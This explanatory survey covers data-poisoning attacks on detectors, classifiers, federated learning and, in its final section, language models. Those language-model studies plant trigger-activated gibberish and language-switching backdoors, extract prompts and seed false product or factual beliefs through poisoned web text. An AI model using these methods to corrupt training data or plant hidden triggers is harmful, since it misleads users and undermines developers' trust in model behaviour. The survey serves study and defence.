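Perdisci and colleagues set their limit at 1% because they consider even that rate of false positives intolerable for a signature that blocks traffic. One of Kim and Karp's recordings covers a day at a research laboratory and contains about 102,000 incoming web connections, of which 1,396 came from worms. On this traffic, a detector that caught every worm but also flagged 1% of the other connections would produce about 1,000 false positives.

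If the detector only raises alerts, the staff have about 2,400 to check that day, and four in ten are false. This wastes time, and after a few weeks they may stop reading the alerts carefully, but every legitimate visitor still gets through. If the detector blocks traffic, about 1,000 legitimate connections fail. If they are all requests for the same page, that page is offline, even though the overall error rate is still 1%.

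Some systems block more than the matching connection. Kim and Karp note that the detector Bro can be configured to change a router's rules to block all traffic from any address that has sent a known worm. One false match could then completely cut off a customer, or a whole office that shares an address.

Operators could avoid this by having a person approve each signature, but Kim and Karp point out that this would slow down a process that was automated for speed. They instead propose a training period in which people check the signatures and add unsuitable ones to the forbidden list. Setting a very low limit on false positives is only a partial fix, because a correlated outlier attack can then make the detector miss the worm.

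### Harmless files that antivirus programs removed

Antivirus programs often quarantine or delete what they detect, so a false positive can disable software that people need. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had accused it of secretly trying for years to make rival products flag harmless files. According to them, staff inserted malicious code into copies of common legitimate files and submitted these anonymously to VirusTotal, which antivirus companies use to share samples. Rivals that learned to detect the altered copy could then also flag the original. The former employees named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets.

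Kaspersky Lab denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors into false positives. Executives at the three rival companies told Reuters that somebody had tried to induce such errors, but they did not say that Kaspersky was responsible. The allegation against Kaspersky therefore rests on two unnamed people.

Kaspersky had also openly shown that antivirus companies copied one another's verdicts. In 2010 it labelled ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, and within days up to 14 other companies were flagging them too. The VirusTotal experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that attackers can still use shared verdicts to cause false positives.

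### Teaching a backbone detector to accept a flood

Signature learners look for known attacks, while anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something differs from it. The backbone detector from the earlier sections is an anomaly detector. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured how far poisoning could reduce its ability to detect a denial-of-service attack.

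The study used data from Abilene, a backbone network that connected 12 sites. Every five minutes, the network recorded the volume of traffic on 54 links, which gave 2,016 sets of measurements a week. Traffic between two sites usually crosses several links, and busy periods affect many links at once, so the 54 volumes do not vary independently.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the combinations of links along which traffic varies most. The detector keeps the four strongest combinations, and together they define the normal subspace, meaning the set of traffic patterns that the detector treats as ordinary. For a new measurement y, it calculates the part that these patterns cannot explain:

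r = (I − PPᵀ)(y − ȳ)

Here ȳ is the average traffic, the columns of P are the four combinations, and I is the identity matrix. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold. A flood of traffic from one site to another raises the volume on one path, which normally leaves a large unexplained part.

The attacker makes traffic on that path vary so much during the training week that the detector includes the path in the normal subspace. The attacker does this by intermittently sending extra traffic, which the researchers call chaff. A steady stream would raise the average without making the traffic more variable.

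Suppose a detector models normal traffic on three links with one component. Traffic on link 1 normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 units, and traffic on links 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The normal subspace is then the direction of link 1, and a flood of 20 units on link 2 stands out clearly. If the attacker adds chaff with a standard deviation of 12 to link 2, that link varies more than link 1, and its direction becomes the normal subspace. The detector then classifies the next flood on link 2 as normal. In real data, the links vary together and the chaff usually turns the subspace only part of the way towards the attacked path, so some floods still cause an alarm.

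### One week of chaff, or several

Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled one of the 12 sites and added chaff for a week before the flood. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that raised average traffic on the links along the attacked path by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase in traffic raised the miss rate to 24%. These figures are for an attacker who watched the traffic at the compromised site and added more chaff when traffic was heavy. Adding chaff at random times was less effective.

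Huang and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, reported slightly different figures in 2011. For the same 10% increase, the share of missed floods rose from 3.67% to 28%. Both reports describe an attacker who can observe traffic only where the chaff enters the network, so the difference probably comes from experimental details. In both, the detector still caught about three-quarters of the floods.

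An attacker can do better by starting weeks earlier and adding chaff gradually. The operator removes flagged traffic before each weekly retraining, so a large amount of chaff may never reach the training data. A small amount gets through and shifts the normal subspace slightly, so the detector lets through a little more the following week. This is called the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice the water slowly heating up.

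Rubinstein and colleagues reported that increasing the traffic by 5% a week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. The compounded increase is about 16%, so the attacker uses more chaff in total than in the single-week attack but never makes a large jump. Huang and colleagues compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The 5% and 15% rates greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower rates took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice.

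Keeping more than four components did not help. The group later developed ANTIDOTE, a detector that extreme values influence less.

### Did false alarms rise as well?

Rubinstein and colleagues report only the floods that the poisoned detector missed, and they leave attacks that raise false positives to future work. Their results therefore show an integrity violation on one path but do not establish that the detector worked normally on the rest of the network. More false alarms there could reveal the attack to an operator.

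The three-link example suggests that it might not. Once link 2 has displaced link 1 from the normal subspace, the subspace no longer accounts for the ordinary variation on link 1. If the alarm threshold stays at 5 units outside the subspace, link 1 alone will trigger an alarm about 60% of the time. Retraining normally adjusts the threshold to the new data, which would prevent most of these alarms. But with a threshold of, say, 30 units, the detector would usually also miss a flood of 20 units on link 3, which the attacker never touched.

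The actual detector keeps four components and the chaff is much weaker, so the side effects are likely to be smaller. Even so, an operator testing such a detector should count missed attacks on other paths as well as false alarms, because a stable number of alarms could mean either that the detector is working properly or that its threshold has risen and it has become less sensitive everywhere.

### Industrial plants and a more stubborn detector

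Slow poisoning works better against some detectors that retrain on live data than against others. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested it by feeding false sensor readings to detectors for industrial plants. The detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. These networks had learned to reconstruct only normal readings, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

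The researchers generated poisoned readings in two ways. One moved step by step from normal readings towards those of the planned attack, much like the Boiling Frog schedule. The other calculated which readings would change the trained network most in the attacker's favour. Both could make a detector miss attacks, but only those of a few types and sizes. On recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks they considered relevant.

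One plausible reason is that the readings in a plant are physically connected. When a pump runs, the level in a tank has to change and the flow through a pipe has to match. An attacker who falsifies one sensor leaves the others unchanged, and the detector has learned how the readings relate. But on the backbone, the attacker's chaff was real traffic, so it raised the volume consistently on every link along its path.

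A later version of the work, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), put more weight on the attacks that succeeded and reported that both methods were effective on synthetic and real plant data. Although the two papers do not justify calling neural detectors safe, they show that a detector's exposure depends on how many of its inputs the attacker can change consistently, and that retraining on live data is not enough by itself for an attack to work.

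## Estimating the damage to neural networks and federated learning

The same share of poisoned data can barely affect a neural network's accuracy or reduce it substantially, depending on the attack. In experiments on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, researchers added poisoned photographs equal in number to 3% of the clean ones. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points with mislabelled photographs and by 13.7 points with the strongest attack. A better attack could do more damage, but many experiments give the attacker resources that real attackers rarely have, such as a copy of the training data.

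### One bad digit among a hundred

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how an attacker can calculate a harmful training example instead of guessing one. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label, and then changes its features in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's loss on a separate validation set. The attacker retrains the model after every step and stops when another step would barely increase the loss.

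To find that direction, the attacker has to know how the trained model would change if the poisoned example moved slightly. This is fairly easy to work out for a support vector machine, because its boundary depends only on the examples that lie close to it or on the wrong side of it, and it shifts smoothly as long as the same examples stay in that group. Biggio and colleagues could therefore derive an exact formula for the effect.

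They tested the attack on models that learned to tell two handwritten digits apart from 100 examples. In the runs they present, a single poisoned example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training data behind the lower error rates also included one randomly mislabelled digit, so the increase comes from the calculated changes to the image. In one case, these changes straightened the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1.

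Poisoning one example in 101, about 1% of the data, forces an error rate of only about 1% on the best possible learner. The rest of the damage came from how this model learns and from the tiny training set. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) repeated the attack on larger sets of digits, keeping the poisoned share at 3%, and found that it became less effective as the set grew. The 2012 result is therefore a poor guide to a system that trains on tens of thousands of examples.

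### Why deep networks are harder to attack this way

The attacker's calculation has two parts:

∂(validation loss) / ∂(poison) = ∂(validation loss) / ∂w × ∂w / ∂(poison)

Here w stands for the parameters of the trained model. The first factor is easy to calculate for a neural network. The second describes how w depends on one training example. Calculating it exactly uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters, or a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. The standard approximation, called an influence function, is often inaccurate for neural networks.

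Before 2017, attacks of this kind worked only against a limited range of two-class learners. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González et al., 2017) extended them to multi-class learners and neural networks. Its method runs the training procedure backwards to calculate how the result depended on the poisoned example, which avoids the huge matrix.

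This made the attack possible but not practical on a large scale. Its original tests on digits used 1,000 training examples. When Lu and colleagues ran it on MNIST, the full collection of digits, poisoning a convolutional network, the usual type for images, took 2,153 hours (about 90 days) and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. The method creates poisoned examples one at a time, so a fixed share of poison takes longer to produce as the training set grows.

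### What 3% poison has achieved

In the same 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues sped up the attack by training a second neural network to produce the poison. This network takes clean, labeled images and returns altered images with the same labels. The researchers alternated between training the attacker's network and training the classifier. They updated the attacker's network to raise the classifier's loss on validation images, allowing for how the classifier would change in response, and trained the classifier for 20 ordinary steps. Finally, they trained a new classifier from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together and measured its accuracy.

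With 3% poison, accuracy on digits fell by 1.1 points for the convolutional network and 1.5 points for a simpler three-layer network. ResNet-18 lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. Simple mislabelling did far less damage: the two digit networks lost only about 0.1 points each, even when the researchers added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones.

Keeping the type of model secret is an unreliable protection, because an attacker can make effective poison using a different type. Poison that Lu and colleagues made for the three-layer network lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.6 points, about half as much as poison made for the convolutional network itself. Poison made for the convolutional network damaged the three-layer network about as much as poison made for the three-layer network did.

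### Choosing a bad model first

A year later, the same researchers more than doubled the damage to ResNet-18 with the attack in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). They first create a bad model by changing a trained model's parameters directly, without using any data. They then look for poisoned examples that would make ordinary training produce that model.

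Changing the parameters directly does much more damage than poisoning the training data. Lu and colleagues changed the convolutional network's parameters by somewhat less than their 2022 poisoning attack had, and accuracy fell by 24.8 points, compared with 1.1 points from the attack. Bad models therefore exist close to good ones, and the attacker's difficulty is getting training to produce them.

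Training settles where the pulls of all the examples on the parameters cancel out. If g is the average gradient of the loss at the target model, and ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean example, the attacker needs

g(clean) + ε · g(poison) = 0

The attack, called gradient canceling, starts with a random sample of clean images and adjusts their pixels, but not their labels, until the left side is as close to zero as possible.

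This equation also shows that some bad models are out of reach. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that estimates probabilities, the quantity w · g(clean) measures how strongly the clean data push the target's weights to shrink. The push is strong if the target is confidently wrong about many clean examples. To hold the weights in place, the poison has to push outwards. An example does this only if the target model classifies it correctly, and the push fades as the model becomes more certain, so no single example can contribute more than about 0.28. With two classes, the target is therefore out of reach unless

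ε ≥ τ = max{ w · g(clean) / 0.28, 0 }

If the clean data push inwards with a strength of 0.1, for instance, the attacker needs at least 36 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Making the poisoned examples more extreme would not help. Models that predict a number by least squares have no such protection, because a single example can pull on them without limit. A tiny amount of poison can move them anywhere, just as it could move the average in the earlier example.

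For neural networks, a similar condition is necessary but not sufficient. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost at three levels of poison. The target column gives the loss the attacker was aiming for. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Model and data | Accuracy before (%) | Lost at 3% (points) | Lost at 10% | Lost at 100% | Target | Estimated threshold τ |
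|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 115% |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.0 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 248% |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 129% |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 108% |

These percentages are the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, so 100% means that half of the combined data is poisoned. At that level, the losses come close to the target for most of the models, partly because the attacker was not aiming for more. A more damaging target would usually have a higher threshold.

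An attacker can do serious damage with less poison than the threshold, as the 3% column shows. The threshold applies only to one exact set of parameters, and the attacker can choose a set that is easier to reach. When Lu and colleagues halved all the weights of the bad logistic regression model, its predictions stayed the same, but the threshold fell from 115% to 54% and the loss at 3% poison rose from 23 to 44 points. The values in the table come from the two-class formula, which predicted the results better than the proven limits did. For ten classes, the proven limits are about four times lower.

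The losses in the table are probably too high for an attacker who can only supply ordinary image files. Lu and colleagues let the poisoned images contain pixel values outside the range of the clean data, which ordinary image files cannot store. When they clipped the poisoned digits to that range, the loss at 3% fell from 23 to 11.3 points for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the three-layer network, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. If clipping also halved the loss for ResNet-18, about 7 points would remain.

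Both papers assume that the attacker knows the model and has the clean training data, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge is not always realistic. Letting the attacker replace clean images, instead of only adding to them, made little difference. With 3% poison, it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by another 0.07 points.

A loss of 7 to 14 points might not make an image classifier useless, but a test before deployment should reveal it. The survey *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives this as the main reason researchers design most indiscriminate attacks for victims who train their own models.

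### Making a network wrong about one image

Changing one chosen prediction takes much less poison. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 500 of the CIFAR-10 training images (1%) too slightly for a person to notice and kept their correct labels. An attack succeeded only if the network put one particular test image into the wrong class the attacker had chosen. If nothing else changes, one new error among 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

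The researchers tried to get each of 100 pictures of planes classified as each of the nine other classes, training eight networks for each combination of picture and class. The attack worked 79% of the time on average. It worked on all eight networks for 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for another 17%.

Xu and colleagues can partly predict these differences without running an attack. They train clean networks and record how often the networks classify each image correctly throughout training. Images that the networks recognise early and consistently tend to be hard to poison. The attack succeeded 47% of the time for the 50 planes that the networks classified correctly most consistently, and 94% of the time for the 50 they classified correctly least consistently. Success also depends on which wrong class the attacker chooses. For pictures of birds, average success ranged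 from 60% for the hardest wrong class to 84% for the easiest.

With less poison, the gap between images widens. These are the success rates for pictures of dogs, which are generally easy to attack:

| Share of training images replaced | Consistently recognised dogs | Inconsistently recognised dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

Altering just 50 of 50,000 images changed the network's answer for some dogs about two-thirds of the time. Some of this success may not be due to the poison, because the least consistent images include some that a clean network usually gets wrong anyway. In a separate comparison of wrong classes, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted.

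The score works better for extreme cases than for ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the main attack's success was only −0.14, although it reached −0.51 for another attack. The score did not predict success consistently on TinyImageNet, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to the dataset having only 500 training images per class. An operator could use the score to decide which inputs to check first but should not treat a good score as proof of safety.

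The differences help a defender less against an attacker who would be satisfied with any mistake, and so can choose an easy target, than against the contractor who wants to block a rival's bid and has only one target, which may be hard. Xu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the training data and the model, and note that success falls sharply for attackers who have to practise on a substitute.

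The threshold from the 2023 paper lets us compare narrow and broad damage directly. For models that misclassify one chosen image, Xu and colleagues calculated that it averaged between 0.04% and 0.34% of the training data, depending on the classes involved. For the ResNet-18 model that lost 21.7 points of accuracy, the corresponding ten-class threshold is about 32%, roughly 100 times as high or more. These thresholds are only minimum requirements, and those for single images varied widely, but the gap helps explain why small amounts of poison are better suited to integrity violations than to availability violations.

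### When all the training data is altered

Losses are much larger in some experiments because they alter the whole training set. Researchers call the altered data unlearnable examples, and usually create them to protect data from people who train on it without permission. Zhu and colleagues describe a company that publishes video frames from car cameras with faint alterations that make them useless for training. Approved researchers receive a key and software that removes the alterations.

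Error-minimising noise is one way to poison training data. An algorithm adds a faint pattern to each picture, chosen to make the correct label as easy as possible for a network to predict. The network can then reduce its training loss by learning which patterns go with which labels, and it learns little about the objects in the pictures. New photographs do not contain the patterns, so the network has almost nothing to base its predictions on.

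In their 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of altered images:

| Share of training images altered | Accuracy on normal photographs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 93.1% |
| 60% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 86.9% |
| 100% | 19.9% |

With ten classes, random guessing would give 10% accuracy. Altering the last fifth of the images did far more damage than altering the first four-fifths, because the shortcut does not work on clean images. As long as some of those remain, the network has to learn to recognise objects.

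The equation for gradient canceling leads to the same conclusion. An attacker who only adds data has to cancel the gradient of the clean examples, while one who alters every example leaves no clean gradient to cancel. Adding poisoned data can never achieve this because the clean examples stay in the training set, and they still make up half of it when the attacker adds an equal amount of poison.

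A result at 100% alteration therefore does not show what an attacker who alters 1% of the data could do. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding 3% of the images with error-minimising noise to a clean training set. ResNet-18's accuracy fell by 0.2 points, about as much as with simple mislabelling and far less than the 5.5 points from their own attack. Damage does not grow in proportion to the share of altered data, so dividing the 75-point loss at full alteration by 100 would give a misleading estimate for 1%.

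This limits how much protection unlearnable examples can offer. A photographer who alters every picture in a portfolio may still contribute only a tiny part of a company's training data, and the company's model would work almost as well as before. Lu and colleagues mention criticism that the technique gives users "a false sense of security".

### Federated learning and the number of hostile participants

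In federated learning, one hostile participant can move the shared model anywhere if the server simply averages the changes it receives. Designers have developed Byzantine-robust methods, which aim to work even if some participants send arbitrary values because of a fault or malice. One approach takes the median of the values received for each parameter.

Suppose nine honest participants propose changes to one parameter of −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and so on up to 0.5. The median is 0.1, so the parameter increases. If an attacker adds two participants who both send −0.3, the median falls to 0 and the parameter stops changing. With four such participants, the median is −0.1 and the parameter moves in the wrong direction. The attack is hard to detect because an honest participant also sent −0.3.

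Fang and colleagues, in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), tested whether attackers can exploit this remaining influence. They treated the choice of hostile changes as an optimisation problem and attacked four Byzantine-robust methods on four real datasets. The attacks substantially increased the models' error rates. They also adapted two defences against data poisoning to this setting. One worked well in some cases, but neither was effective enough in every case.

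Shejwalkar and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that such results overstate the danger to federated learning in production, because realistic attackers control too few participants to do much damage. An attacker needs only 20 participants to control a fifth of an experiment with 100, but would need two million phones to control the same share of a service that runs on ten million.

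In the median example, if 9,000 honest participants send values spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, nine hostile ones, or about 0.1%, can lower the median only from 0.1 to 0.0996. Large services also tend to use a small sample of participants in each round. If each round includes 50 participants and 0.1% of all participants are hostile, about 95% of rounds will include no hostile ones.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many participants an attacker can control, which depends on the service. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the participants. A service for phones may also be vulnerable if it cannot tell real phones from simulated ones, because an attacker could create thousands of participants cheaply. An operator can estimate the risk by working out what it would cost to control 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the participants in a typical round.

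*SoK* (2025) compares attacks and defences in a common benchmark, which makes it easier to see whether a defence works only against the attack its designers had in mind. *XFED* (2026) examines attacks on Byzantine-robust methods by hostile participants who do not work together. Such an attack removes the need for coordination, but the attacker must still control enough participants. Neither a benchmark nor a new attack can establish how many participants an attacker would control in a particular service.

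The table lists the main results for both kinds of training. The poisoned share is a percentage of the clean examples when the attacker adds data, and a percentage of the whole training set when the attacker alters or replaces data.

| Setting | Attacker's share | Accuracy lost | Is the assumption realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine trained on 100 digits | 1% added | Error rose from 2–5% to 15–20% | Rarely: the training set is tiny and the attacker knows all of it |
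| Convolutional network on digits, 2023 attack with clipping | 3% added | 5.9 points | Partly: the share is plausible, but the attacker knows the model and the data |
| ResNet-18 on photographs, 2022 attack | 3% added | 5.5 points | Partly, for the same reason |
| ResNet-18 on photographs, 2023 attack | 3% added | 13.7 points | Less so: it also allows pixel values that image files cannot store |
| ResNet-18 on photographs, 2023 attack | 100% added | 18.3 points | Rarely: half of the combined data is poison |
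| One chosen photograph of a plane | 1% replaced | About 0.01 points overall; the attack succeeds 79% of the time on average | Partly: the share is plausible, but the attacker knows the model and the data |
| Error-minimising noise | 3% added | 0.2 points | Yes, but the attack hardly works |
| Error-minimising noise | 80% altered | 8.1 points | Only if one party supplies most of the data |
| Error-minimising noise | 100% altered | 75 points | Only if one party supplies all of the data |
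| Byzantine-robust federated learning | Varies with the number of participants | Substantial in experiments | Disputed for services with millions of phones, more plausible with a few organisations |

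## Language and image generators: failure on a trigger or failure everywhere

In research on poisoned language models, a denial-of-service attack plants a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when a trigger appears in its input. The model works normally the rest of the time, so this meaning is much narrower than the usual one, in which the attack makes a system unavailable to everyone.

Despite its name, this attack is an integrity violation by the four questions from earlier, because few inputs fail. Standard tests miss it because they don't contain the trigger. Only people whose prompts contain the trigger lose service, and they may not have typed it themselves. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a publisher could put the trigger on its own web pages, so that a chatbot would produce nonsense when it reads one of them to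 answer a question.

Graf and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks phrases that people do type, so that nobody can get a useful answer on a certain topic.

### Poisoning a model before it becomes a chatbot

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using a smaller collection of text that people have checked more carefully. Zhang and colleagues poisoned only the first stage and tested whether the effects survived the second.

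The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million, and was inserted at random. It imitated chatbot conversations in formats different from the one the finished chatbot would use, because a real attacker would not know that format. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO).

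The researchers trained separate models for four attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Context extraction | The model repeats its prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreak | The model complies with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in harmful answers |
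| Belief manipulation | The model favours a product or a false claim | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

To recognise gibberish automatically, they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the language model gives token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 100 means the typical token had a probability of about 1%. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under a separate, clean model was above 100. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

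The researchers first poisoned 0.1% of tokens in the gibberish attack, but 0.01% worked about as well. At 0.001%, or one million tokens, the attack still clearly persisted through post-training.

These models were weaker than commercial ones. They received only 5% of the training given to OLMo, the open model whose code the researchers used. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Their weakness may have affected the jailbreak result. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text instead of a harmful answer, so the attack changed their behaviour without achieving its aim. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model might learn the intended behaviour.

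### A false belief needs no trigger

Belief manipulation affects everyone who asks about the subject, because it changes the model's ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, and wrote 50 questions for each. They put 40 of each set of questions in the poisoned training data, with answers that always favoured the same side, and kept ten for testing. In the factual comparisons, the favoured answer was always false. After post-training, one of the models wrote that Texas is smaller in area than California.

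The attack counted as successful if the model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the opposite answer. This measure detects even a slight bias, so a success does not mean that the model always gives the wrong answer.

This is an integrity violation because it affects only one class of questions, which makes it resemble a subpopulation attack. A general test of knowledge would reveal it only by chance. Users are also less likely to notice it than gibberish, because the answers are fluent.

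Graf and colleagues tested three of the product pairs on models trained with twice the usual amount of text per parameter for such experiments. In the runs below, the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. The table shows how much the poison raised the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the attacker's product, relative to a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters | After pretraining (percentage points) | After fine-tuning on clean conversations |
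|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining produced about the same bias at every size, but fine-tuning removed most of it from the larger models. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias even in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different fine-tuning data and different comparisons, so it is unclear why their results differ.

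False claims are harder to filter out than gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. This makes sense because the rewriting model is supposed to preserve a text's meaning, and gibberish has no meaning to preserve.

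### Why a fixed number of documents can plant a trigger

Zhang and colleagues described the attacker's effort as a share of the training data, so doubling the data would double the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues tested this for the gibberish backdoor by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each combination three times.

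They then gave each model the openings of 300 texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text became noticeably worse. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. Learning from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

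A likely reason is that clean text does not contain the trigger. Billions of clean tokens teach the model how to continue ordinary sentences, but hardly any of them affect what it writes after a string it has seen only in the poison. New words were a weak point of SpamBayes for a similar reason. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text.

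The result also held when the researchers resumed the training of an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack was about equally successful at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. It needed more examples when many of them arrived in the same training step, perhaps because the model has to update its parameters on the poison a certain number of times. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same thing, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

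The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. If an attacker instead had to poison 0.001% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, they would need to supply 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many. However, the largest dataset in the study had 260 billion tokens, so applying the constant count to anything bigger is an extrapolation.

Getting 250 documents into the data is also harder than writing them. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages. Their test comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not be enough.

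### Why 250 documents would not ruin every answer

Clean training data helps a poisoned model keep writing normally on ordinary prompts. The largest model in the study was trained on more than 600,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one, and its output stayed coherent without the trigger. A poisoned Pythia model also scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

How much poison general damage would take is a separate question, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, address directly. They trained language models on randomly corrupted text, using higher poisoning rates than studies of backdoors do, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

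Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The results approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the share of corrupted tokens. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training stage.

This is surprising because a simple argument gives an exponent of 2. A small poisoning rate ε shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at the minimum of its loss, where the curve is flat, so a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is 2 whenever the loss changes smoothly with the poisoning rate and the clean model is at a well-defined minimum.

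They propose that rare but informative examples break the rule. A learner that gives extreme examples full weight learns more from clean data but also gives poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on how much poison there is. In their analysis of linear regression, q describes how quickly extreme values become rare, and the damage scales with the amount of poison raised to a power that depends on q. This exponent is q/(q + 2) if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and 2 − 2/q if examples are plentiful. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poison to a tenth would reduce the damage about fourfold in the first case and about 21-fold in the second.

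Even with the lower exponent, poisoning at rates high enough for a backdoor would do little general damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that corrupting 10% of the tokens raised perplexity by 50%, and that the exponent was 0.6. At 0.00016%, the share of the largest model's training tokens that came from the 250 documents, perplexity would rise by about 0.07%. Poison designed to do general damage would probably be more effective than random corruption, as it was for image classifiers, but it would have to be hundreds of times more effective for the damage to be noticeable.

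### Does the backdoor survive further training?

Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues seem to disagree about whether post-training removes a backdoor, but they tested different things:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour | Writing gibberish | Switching from English to German |
| Later training | Ordinary clean conversations, with SFT and DPO | German questions with English answers, with SFT only |
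| Result | Survived at 0.001% of tokens | Success fell almost to 0% for Pythia and below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo |

Souly and colleagues used German as a harmless stand-in for bad behaviour. Real safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They simulated it by teaching the model to answer in English even when the question was in German, which directly opposed the hidden behaviour. A hundred such examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. The conversations that Zhang and colleagues used contained good answers but no examples of the trigger, and nothing in them specifically trained the model not to write gibberish after it.

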